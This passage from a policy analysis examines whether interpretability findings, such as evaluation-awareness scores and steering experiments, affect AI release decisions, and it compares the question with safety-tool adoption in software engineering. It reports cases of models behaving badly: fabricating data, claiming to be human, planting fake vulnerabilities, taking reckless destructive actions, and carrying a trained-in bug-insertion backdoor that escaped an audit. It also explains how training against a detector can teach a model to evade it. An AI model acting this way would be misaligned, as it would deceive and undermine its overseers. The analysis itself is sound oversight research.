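Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figure isn't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because the earlier method didn't require the awareness to affect a choice.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises 43 of 100 tests and refuses a harmful request in each of them. If it would have refused all 43 anyway, the test results are a fair guide to its behaviour. If it would have helped with 20 of them, then the tests understate its rate of harmful help by 20 percentage points. The awareness score could be 43% in both cases. Someone deciding on a release needs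 to know how many of those refusals depend on the model recognising a test.

### How much weight the risk reports give to internals

Anthropic's risk reports are a better guide to the importance of interpretability evidence than its system cards, because they argue that a model is safe enough. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. One of the seven kinds of evidence it gives for this claim is headed "Exploratory interpretability investigations". The others include the model's mistakes on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage work unnoticed, and trials of the company's audits on deliberately misaligned models.

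Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic considered it "likely, though not certain" that this would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in many different contexts. It didn't think the work was likely to catch bad behaviour that appears only in situations the researchers hadn't studied. The company compares the field to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in humans either. The same heading, with the word "exploratory", appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February.

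Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes interpretability through steering experiments, which help address the concern that the model may recognise when it is being evaluated, but it doesn't give interpretability a separate heading. Anthropic's "primary mitigation" for this problem is evidence from real internal use, since employees' ordinary work isn't a test for the model to recognise. Steering provides "some evidence" about extreme situations that rarely come up in that work.

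Even so, Anthropic relies on the combination of the two when it concludes that evaluation awareness poses a low risk to its assessment. Steering is a secondary part of that argument. The company acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal hidden misbehaviour, and that it didn't use steering in its most realistic audits.

One exercise in the update suggests this caution is justified. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring system for everyday use caught it. The exercise tested the audit as a whole, so it doesn't show how well interpretability alone would have done, but it does support relying more on monitoring.

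Incidents have also affected Anthropic's overall rating of alignment risk more visibly than findings from inside its models have. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Mythos 5. (The card's executive summary originally said "low", and the company corrected it on June 25.) It raised the rating to low for the 5.1 models, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It did not attribute the change to a finding from inside a model.

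### What decided the releases

Anthropic says it restricted the release of Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking ability. The alignment evidence favored a wider release, since the company considered this its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure. Anthropic still warned partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. That warning followed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, which interpretability helped to explain.

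The risk of misuse also determined the release terms for later models. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the general release, had classifiers that block or redirect risky requests. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both versions have the same internals relevant to alignment, so a finding about misaligned goals could hardly explain why only Fable 5 went to the public.

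Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite a troubling interpretability finding. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. In alignment tests, it behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, released in May, and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

The arrangement was much the same in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, and that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

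### How far each use got

On the five levels of use, several of these findings plausibly reached someone with power over a release. None clearly reached level 5.

| Use of interpretability | Highest level the evidence supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating odd behaviour in Opus 4.6 | 4 (read by a decider) | Anthropic used the work in a risk report, which its policy requires senior leaders to judge |
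| Monitoring activations during Mythos Preview's training | 3 (run routinely) | Staff sampled transcripts regularly and fixed some training problems |
| Steered audit in the 24-hour test | 4, probably | Research leaders reviewed a recommendation based on all the assessments |
| Suppressing signs of a test in Mythos Preview | 4 | The result supports a conclusion in the alignment risk update |
| Finding that Mythos 5 represented reckless actions as transgressive | 4, probably | Anthropic included it in its summary of the alignment evidence |
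| Scoring evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 | 3 | Anthropic reports the same score for four models |

A level 4 rating here depends on Anthropic's description of its own procedures. No published minutes show which findings the leaders discussed or for how long.

Monitoring activations during training came closest to informing a decision, despite its lower place in the table. Staff changed something because of a result, which would count as an action under the definition Orgad and colleagues propose. The decision concerned a training task, not a release, but such fixes can still affect deployment because they change the model that leaders later have to approve. A training problem that staff fix in time never becomes a reason to delay a launch, so counting delayed or cancelled releases would understate interpretability's influence.

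### What this means for OpenAI and Google

These cases can't show how much weight other developers give to interpretability. Google's probes in Gemini read the model's activations, but they are a product safeguard. A company could run such probes without using evidence from the model's internals to judge whether the model is safe to release.

System cards would only partly show how developers compare in their use of interpretability. A developer can study a model's activations and leave the results out of its card. It can also write a long section on internals when the findings didn't matter to the decision. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's cards with some from OpenAI and Google, but it assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are. An outsider would also need to know what each company's leaders saw before they approved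 a release, and what result would have made them refuse.

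## What keeps interpretability findings from changing a deployment decision?

Developers haven't said in advance which interpretability findings would be bad enough to stop a release, and nobody knows how often such findings are wrong. These are probably the two main barriers. Shortages of time, access and money also matter, but a company with plenty of all three would still have no rule for acting on a worrying result.

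Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 without having fully resolved an interpretability finding about the model's honesty, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. When researchers used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, deception rose slightly more than it had in earlier models. In some transcripts the model fabricated data, claimed to be human, or put invented vulnerabilities into a codebase after failing to find real ones. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a blog post that quotes the system card at length, reports that the researchers called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty might depend on its situation resembling a test.

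The finding appeared in the card's executive summary, so someone with power over the release probably read it. Anthropic considered the effect modest overall, and releasing the model may have been reasonable. But according to the blog post, the company didn't make its threshold clear, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger increase in deception would have delayed the launch.

The evidence is stronger for some barriers than for others. In the table, "documented" means that published sources show the condition exists at AI developers, even if no one has shown that it changed a particular decision.

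| Barrier | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities or behaviour, not internals | Documented | The frameworks themselves |
| Findings have no agreed error rate | Documented | Researchers' accounts of the field |
| Deciders can't check a finding themselves | Inferred from toolkit studies | Data scientists misread simpler tools |
| Little time separates the final model from launch | Documented at Anthropic | Comments in its system cards |
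| Staff must rebuild some tools for each model | Conjecture as a cause of delay | How the tools work |
| The company that pays for a delay judges the evidence | Documented | Governance rules |
| Outsiders lack access to weights | Documented | Studies of external testing |
| Using a detector in training may spoil it as a test | Conjecture | Reasoning about incentives in training |

### Thresholds for capabilities, not internals

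Most developers decide how much protection a model needs by testing whether it reaches *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that these thresholds stand in for risk without measuring it. Reaching one can show that a model could help someone build a weapon, but not how likely that is to happen. US aviation rules, by contrast, limit the likelihood of harm itself. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

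Findings about a model's internals fit poorly into a system based on capability thresholds because they mostly concern what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. If features linked to deception were active unusually often in a model that scored below every threshold, the finding would not trigger any action. It would matter mainly if it showed that the model had hidden some of its abilities during testing.

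Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds, all based on capability or usage. Even the one for misaligned AI depends on how capable the model is and how much people rely on it. The company's plan includes interpretability for only one threshold, which is reached when AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. There the company promises alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" (the study of a model's internal mechanisms), but it doesn't define a failing result. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version, notes that the company commits to pursue goals at this threshold but says they aren't hard commitments.

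That plan should now be in force. Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it observed in current models.

Capability thresholds are a good safety test for weaker models because testers can measure abilities fairly directly, and a model too weak to do serious damage is safe whatever its goals are. This reasoning gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic expects that arguments that its models won't commit sabotage may at first rely heavily on what the models can't do, but will later need evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence.

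### Unadopted practices and missing methods

The 2026 version of SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, helps show whether developers are ignoring good methods or the methods do not exist yet. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The assessment also calculated a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion.

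| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

Developers may be able to improve governance by adopting existing practices. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal audits, but only a few developers have promised something similar. Risk analysis may need new methods, because even the best commitments from all 12 companies add up to only 39%.

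Interpretability looks mainly like an innovation problem. SaferAI counts advanced interpretability techniques for detecting deception among *assurance processes*, which provide evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities. The median score for these processes among the 12 companies was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Eight companies scored zero on setting a threshold these processes must meet, but ten scored at least 50% for their go/no-go decision protocols. Most developers have therefore written down how they decide on a release without specifying what assurance evidence would be good enough.

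Companies may use methods they leave out of their frameworks, so a low ceiling doesn't prove that methods are missing. Companies may also break their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before its 2026 rewrite. They also acknowledge that their criteria are deliberately demanding.

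### How developers justify a release

Developers can bring different kinds of evidence into a deployment decision through a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Several other industries use safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to use them for particular risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes two difficulties. The first is that there is little guidance on how to fit the results of risk analysis into the argument. The second is that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, so they work less well when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and it may create a false sense of safety.

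A single finding can also matter less when a safety argument rests on several claims. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four claims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. An ambiguous finding from a model's activations would weaken only part of the last claim. Clear evidence of a hidden goal would directly contradict the conclusion, but current methods rarely produce evidence that clear.

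Companies have become more open about external releases, but researchers know far less about how they decide to let their own staff use a model. Some suspect that few formal rules for this exist. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is one of the few internal-use reviews described in public.

### How often would a flagged model have a fault?

An executive who reads that a test has flagged a model needs to know how likely the model is to have the fault. This depends on how often the test is wrong and how common the fault is.

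Suppose 2% of candidate models have a serious hidden fault. A test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that a flagged model has the fault is

(2% × 95%) / (2% × 95% + 98% × 5%) = 1.9% / 6.8% ≈ 28%

The test correctly classifies about 95% of sound models and about 95% of faulty ones, yet nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. Sound models are so much more common that the roughly 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the faulty models.

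Suppose staff run a second test, with the same error rates, on every flagged model. The tests are independent if a sound model that triggers a false alarm on the first test is no more likely than other sound models to trigger one on the second, and the same holds for missed faults. The table shows results for 40,000 hypothetical models, a number chosen to avoid fractions.

| | Faulty models | Sound models | Share with the fault |
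|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 800 | 39,200 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first test | 760 | 1,960 | 28% |
| Flagged by both tests | 722 | 98 | 88% |
| Passed by the first test | 40 | 37,240 | 0.1% |

Two flags make a much stronger case for delaying deployment than one, but a rule requiring both would let 78 faulty models through instead of 40.

Independence between the two tests is hard to achieve. If both react to the same harmless quirk, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. If it repeated 60% of them instead of 5%, 1,176 sound models would get two flags, and the share of twice-flagged models with the fault would drop from 88% to 38%. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern, arguing that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If the first finding comes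 from activations, a better second test might use a different kind of evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in monitored internal use.

After one flag, a 28% chance of a serious fault can be enough to justify delaying a release. If the delay would cost $20 million and let staff fix the fault, it is worthwhile when releasing a faulty model would do more than about $72 million of damage ($20 million ÷ 0.279). After two independent flags, that threshold falls to about $23 million. For the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, even one flag would justify a long delay.

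The formula is hard to use because nobody knows the numbers to put into it. If 0.2% of models had the fault, a flagged model would have a 4% chance of having it, and if 10% did, the chance would be 68%. Developers release too few models to learn from experience how common the fault is. They can estimate a test's detection rate by planting faults in models and running the test on them, but small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If a test catches 19 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. Faults that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones.

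The field has no common standard for settling such questions. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability lacks clear signals of success. Barez and colleagues propose a shared framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Other safeguards have a similar problem. SaferAI found no framework that set a measurable target such as "fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed". A company can at least count successful attacks, but it may never find out whether a suspected hidden goal was real.

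### Can the people deciding check the finding?

Chief executives probably can't check interpretability findings for themselves, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Even those with a technical background are unlikely to rerun an analysis of a model's internals before approving a release. The toolkit studies suggest that reading the results wouldn't be enough, since most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues tested couldn't explain the score on much simpler charts.

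Executives depend on summaries, and a summary can soften a finding. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the Opus 4.7 alignment section with staff discussions on Slack. Mythos Preview judged the section fair but described some of the opening bullet points as "milder" than the detailed sections or the language researchers had used while working. The executive summary, as quoted in *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, reports a slightly larger increase in deception with a modest overall effect. That sentence omits the researchers' more troubling interpretation, that some of Opus 4.7's honesty might depend on test-like conditions.

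A model's opinion of a report about a closely related model is weak evidence, though Anthropic broadly agreed with the model's comments on the assessment's limits. An executive who reads only the summary could easily miss the difference between a finding that deception rose a little and a caveat that the honesty tests may not apply outside testing.

### Too little time before launch

The same review said that staff had put the Opus 4.7 assessment together "under real time pressure". They would have liked more time to explain the results on evaluation awareness, and they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic also acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* highlights the company's admission that a misaligned model could have influenced the tests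 this way.

Deadlines may be a bigger obstacle for interpretability findings than for test scores. A capability test can produce a score overnight, but researchers may need weeks to explain an unexpected feature inside a model. If a fixed launch date comes first, they can only report the finding as unresolved, which makes it easier to set aside.

New models may also need new tools. An SAE is trained on one model's activations, and its features don't automatically carry over to a model with different activations. Probes at least need their thresholds rechecked. This work could use up much of the time before launch, though no developer is known to have published how long it takes. The Opus 4.7 card suggests that a well-equipped company can do it in time. It came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card and reported the same procedure for monitoring activations during training, with features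 for much the same concepts. Repeating a familiar check like this is probably quicker than explaining a new result.

### The company pays for the delay and judges the evidence

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. It also depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Better interpretability helps only with the first.

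A developer that delays a release loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, and its own leaders decide whether the evidence justifies that loss. OpenAI's leadership, for example, is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting remaining risks. This is the product manager's conflict of interest on a larger scale. An uncertain finding makes it easier for that conflict to affect the decision, because an executive who wants to launch can truthfully say that the feature found in the model might mean something else.

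Developers can also reasonably cite competition as an argument against delay. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It therefore won't commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry. The argument may be right, but every developer can make it, and SaferAI warns that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

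Outside reviewers could reduce the conflict of interest, but many audits described as external aren't very independent. Studies cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that the developer often chose the assessor, paid them, and set the scope, and that it might be able to block publication of bad results. All 12 companies that SaferAI assessed scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings.

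Some companies have partial checks. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, gained the power to request external reviews of risk reports, and the company now needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it chooses. A reviewer can tell the public that the evidence is weak, but the company still decides whether to deploy.

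Developers are sometimes willing to delay a release. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A general concern about the pace of development was enough for that pause, which makes it more plausible that a clear and alarming interpretability finding would be too.

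### Outsiders can't examine the model

Developers of the most powerful models usually keep the weights and activations private. Outside assessors who can only send prompts and read answers can't run probes, so they can't independently confirm or dispute a company's account of what it found inside its model.

External assessments are weaker when assessors can't examine a model's internals. Research cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* suggests that tests based only on a model's outputs miss some risks. But deeper access also creates risks, since a leak could let others steal or misuse the model. Researchers have proposed matching the level of access to the level of risk, from limited queries to secure environments where assessors can examine the weights without taking them away.

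Assessors may also need to keep their methods secret, because a company that is given a new probe for deception could train its next model to evade it, perhaps without meaning to. A secure environment could run the probe on the model and reveal only the score, which would hide the probe from the company and the weights from the assessor. Protecting both sides in this way is still largely unexplored.

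Giving outsiders more access might not change many decisions by itself. The company's own researchers already have full access, and their findings haven't clearly stopped a release. An outsider with the same access would still have no agreed error rate or threshold to cite. Outside access would mainly help by making it harder for leaders to dismiss a finding that two separate groups had reached.

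### A detector used in training may stop working as a test

An obvious way for a developer to use a good deception detector is to train the model not to trigger it. But this training rewards the model equally for deceiving less and for deceiving in ways the detector misses, and afterwards the developer can't use the detector to tell which happened.

In the earlier example, a model that passed the test had a 0.1% chance of having the fault. Suppose training against the test removed none of the faults but cut the test's detection rate from 95% to 30%. Then 560 of the 800 faulty models would pass, and a model that passed would have a 1.5% chance of having the fault, not much better than the original 2%. The launch documents would look more reassuring, because the test would flag fewer models.

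A company could weaken a test even without training on it directly. If staff adjust a faulty model and retest it ten times, and each test independently has a 5% chance of missing the fault, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A team that stops at the first pass could release the model with the fault undetected.

There is little evidence that this affects deployment decisions. Anthropic says it hasn't used activations as a direct training signal and, in the system card for Opus 4.5, that it also avoids training on the model's written reasoning. These choices should help keep both kinds of evidence useful, but they rule out a possible way to improve the model. A compromise would be to use some detectors during development and save others for a single check before release. The saved detectors would need to differ from the others, or training against the first set could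 spoil both.

### Where the comparison with fairness toolkits fails

A data scientist at a bank usually gets a fairness toolkit from people they don't know, whereas the people who build an interpretability tool at an AI developer often work beside those who use it, as in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and may be the same people. No study has examined this working relationship closely, so its effects must partly be inferred.

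Several barriers from the toolkit studies should matter much less for alignment staff. They don't need to discover that a tool exists, fit it to unfamiliar code or guess what a score means, because they can ask the person who built it. That person can also change the tool if it measures the wrong thing. Practitioners' tendency to overlook or abandon toolkits is therefore weak evidence about whether an alignment team will try a probe.

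Closeness can also cause problems. People who have spent a year on a method may trust its results too much, and colleagues who depend on their help may not challenge them. A toolkit from outside the company at least has users who didn't build it and can report its faults.

Interpretability findings are also harder to agree on than fairness metrics. Two people who run the same fairness measure on the same data will both get a ratio of 0.7 and argue only about whether that is acceptable, whereas two interpretability teams may disagree about whether a feature represents deception at all. The toolkit studies are a better guide to what happens after people accept a result, when someone has to summarise it, decide whether it is serious enough to delay the launch, and persuade the person responsible to wait.

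## What has made safety tools get used?

The best evidence on how to get people to use a tool comes from outside AI safety. Large companies run programs that search code for bugs, and they can measure what share of the reported bugs engineers fix. At Facebook, that share rose from almost none to more than 70% when the company changed when it showed engineers the reports. Studies of responsible-AI tools have produced nothing as clear, and most methods for getting tools used haven't been tested on interpretability findings at AI developers.

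### Why programmers ignored bug-finding tools

*Static analysis* tools read a program's code without running it and point out likely mistakes, such as a calculation that could divide by zero. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at a large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but most had complaints about the ones they had tried.

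| Complaint | Developers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| The results are hard to understand | 19 |
| The tool is hard to customise | 17 |
| The tool doesn't fit the way they work | 15 |
| The output is badly presented, or contains too many warnings or false alarms | 14 |
| The tool gives teams little help in working together | 9 |

Practitioners made similar complaints about fairness toolkits. One developer said of bug-finding tools that "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." We can't tell from the counts which complaint a company should deal with first, and the sample didn't include people who had never tried such a tool.

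### Showing the report at the right moment

Facebook's experience is more informative because the company changed one thing and measured what people did. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company introduced a tool called Infer. At first, the Infer team ran it every night on all the code for Facebook's Android apps. Team members went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers they thought could best fix them, but the developers acted on almost none.

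The team then ran Infer on each change a developer submitted and posted its findings as comments in *code review*, where colleagues check a change before it joins the main code. Developers fixed more than 70% of the problems reported this way. The analysis and its false alarm rate, which the team believed was under 20%, had not changed.

Developers gave two reasons why problems are easier to fix when a tool reports them at code review. They are already thinking about the code then, whereas a report about old code makes them drop their current work and remember how something else was supposed to function. A comment on a new change also reaches the person who just wrote it, while whoever caused an old bug may have left the company.

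Earlier reports are easier to act on, but part of the improvement probably came from which bugs were reported. The nightly run covered code already in the main codebase, while the review comments covered only new problems. Old bugs that cause serious trouble tend to get noticed and fixed, so the ones that remain matter less. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) supports this with a survey in which Google's developers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code they had already submitted.

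Good timing isn't always enough, as Google found. In 2006 the company put warnings from FindBugs on a central dashboard, which few engineers visited. During a week devoted to the warnings in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Google also tried posting the warnings in code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. It stopped doing so in 2011, partly because engineers had lost confidence in FindBugs, which raised too many warnings they saw no reason to act on.

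The other reason was that each engineer could choose which warnings to see, so people working on the same code saw different results. Google's later system lets each project change its settings but doesn't let individuals set their own. Most of the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed had complained that tools were too hard to customise, yet at Google individual settings led people to use the tools less. This shows why it is risky to design a tool from interviews alone.

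### Keeping ignored warnings rare

Google's later system, Tricorder, limits *effective false positives*, the company's term for warnings that developers see but take no positive action on. These include correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand. Checks that stop a program from being built must produce none, and checks that appear in code review must keep them below 10%.

Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning that Tricorder shows them. In January 2018, they clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a tool goes above 10%, the Tricorder team switches the tool off until its makers improve it.

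According to a footnote, one author originally chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers. Google doesn't report testing it against 5% or 20%. Facebook's experience suggests that other limits can work. If developers fix just over 70% of Infer's reports, they leave nearly 30% alone, about three times Google's limit. The comparison is rough because Google counts clicks and Facebook counts fixes. For one type of error especially hard to track down, Facebook's fix rate was only about 50%, but developers still said they appreciated the reports. People seem to tolerate more false alarms when the real problems are serious.

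The most useful part of Google's rule may be that somebody has to respond when users ignore a check. The response can be as simple as adding a detail to a warning. One check warned programmers when they gave a text-formatting function more values than it could use. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong, but each time the programmer had used a kind of placeholder the function didn't accept. The complaints stopped after the team added to the warning that the function accepts only one kind.

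### Giving specialists the results and the power to act

A list of alarms on a dashboard can evidently succeed if reading it is part of someone's job. Facebook's tool Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws, and security engineers search its alarms on a dashboard. When they find a real flaw, they file a task for the product team and explain how to fix it. People acted on close to 80% of the bugs the tool reported.

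Zoncolan also checks new code changes, and a security engineer on duty can block one that looks dangerous. Many ethics specialists, by contrast, can only try to persuade a product manager. In six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe problems in new changes and 122 in existing code.

Another Facebook team succeeded by lowering its ambitions. The researchers had spent ten months on a tool to prove that programs were free of *data races*, errors that can occur when two parts of a program use the same data at once. Engineers were about to redesign the Android app in a way that made data races more likely, and they needed help sooner than the researchers had planned. So the researchers gave up on a complete proof and released a faster tool that could miss some errors.

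Developers fixed more than 2,500 of the problems it found in the year to March 2018. An engineer on the project said that without Infer, which included the new check, the redesign "would not have been tenable." That comes close to decision use, the last of the five levels, because the engineer describes what would have happened without the tool.

Both companies' accounts come from people who worked on the tools and had reason to present them well. The setting also made success easier, because an engineer can often fix a bug in a few minutes without asking anyone, while fixing a problem in a loan model or a chatbot may require new data, retraining or a delayed launch.

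### Tools designed with their users

Some responsible-AI researchers also try to fit their tools into people's ordinary work. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 19 proposed something for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Practitioners helped design many of these. In one study, AI developers and compliance specialists worked on a template for assessing an AI system's impact. Practitioners praised the template for matching the EU AI Act's requirements and for being practical to use.

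The review's main example is Farsight, a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed it with 10 Google employees. Six of the employees had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about possible harms while writing a prompt. Farsight therefore appears inside the software where people write prompts. It shows a warning symbol, news stories about related AI incidents, and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms, which the user can edit.

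The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people. Participants first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause, without help. They then used one of three tools to think about a different application. The comparison tool was a written guide that combined advice from Microsoft with a published list of types of harm. Finally, participants listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

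| Tool used between the two unaided tasks | Average change in number of harms listed |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite, a simpler version | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

People therefore learned something from Farsight that they could use without it, and the simpler version worked at least as well. But seven raters judged the harms people listed afterwards to be no more likely or severe, on average, than those they listed before. The ratings are unreliable because the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Four of the raters had co-written the paper, although they didn't know which tool each participant had used.

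The researchers asked participants to think about harms, so the experiment can't show whether people would open Farsight on their own when busy. It also doesn't show whether people would change an application because of what they found, and the tool didn't help them reduce harms. The best equivalent of Facebook's fix rate would be the share of warnings after which people changed their prompt or dropped the idea.

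The field has few established ways to collect evidence on whether responsible-AI tools work. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education research. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse to judge the quality of studies of new curricula and teaching methods, so that schools can see which ones are backed by good evidence. A similar service for responsible-AI tools would have little to report at first, but it would give toolmakers a reason to test them.

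### Customers and regulation

Customer demand can win funding for responsible-AI work, as it did for explanations of model outputs. Companies find it more persuasive than an argument about their long-term reputation because the money is immediate.

Deng and colleagues found that some practitioners use regulation to argue for a budget by presenting their work as a condition of selling in a regulated market, which gives the whole company a reason to fund it. This works best where a legal or compliance department already has money and influence. Laws not yet in force can help too, and several studies describe companies creating policies and jobs because they expected new rules.

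The example of privacy suggests that law can have a large effect. Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency, and privacy came first in all four. The reviewers attribute this to existing privacy law. European practitioners often said they had first learned about such issues through the EU's data protection regulation. But these findings are about what people know and care about, and a company could take privacy seriously without using any particular tool.

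Laws can apparently lead companies to require fairness testing without ensuring that they do it well. Studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, fields already subject to privacy and discrimination laws, found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement. But they rarely provided much support or assigned people with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised.

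The evidence on customers and regulation is weaker than the evidence from Facebook, because it consists mainly of practitioners explaining why their companies acted. Comparing similar companies with and without a demanding customer, or on either side of a legal threshold, would give stronger evidence.

### What the EU code and California's law ask for

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code's safety chapter, which commits them to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what could invalidate that judgement, how it decided to go ahead, and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

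The code calls for up-to-date testing, such as benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also calls on developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. A company could offer steering experiments as evidence on that point, but it could also rely on other methods, because the code doesn't require evidence from a model's internals.

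California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require any particular method, including interpretability.

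The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Both laws require a company to account for its decision to release a model, but it can do so without examining the model's internals.

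### Would legal duties produce only paperwork?

Some of the people who would use such reports doubt that they will protect anyone. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on AI policy in government or civil society, of whom six were legal or regulatory experts and 13 worked for civil-society organisations. Between July and October 2023, the interviewees examined completed documents such as model cards and system cards, all in formats created by Google, Microsoft or Meta.

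The participants considered the documents valuable but worried about their longer-term effects. The researchers grouped these worries into four barriers:

- Companies treat the people affected by a system as a secondary concern.
- They document models that make them look good instead of the riskiest ones.
- They rely too much on transparency to bring about change.
- They pass responsibility for safe use on to the user.

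These worries came from a disagreement about the documents' purpose. Participants wanted them to protect people from harm, but thought companies used them to promote self-regulation and shape society's standards for AI.

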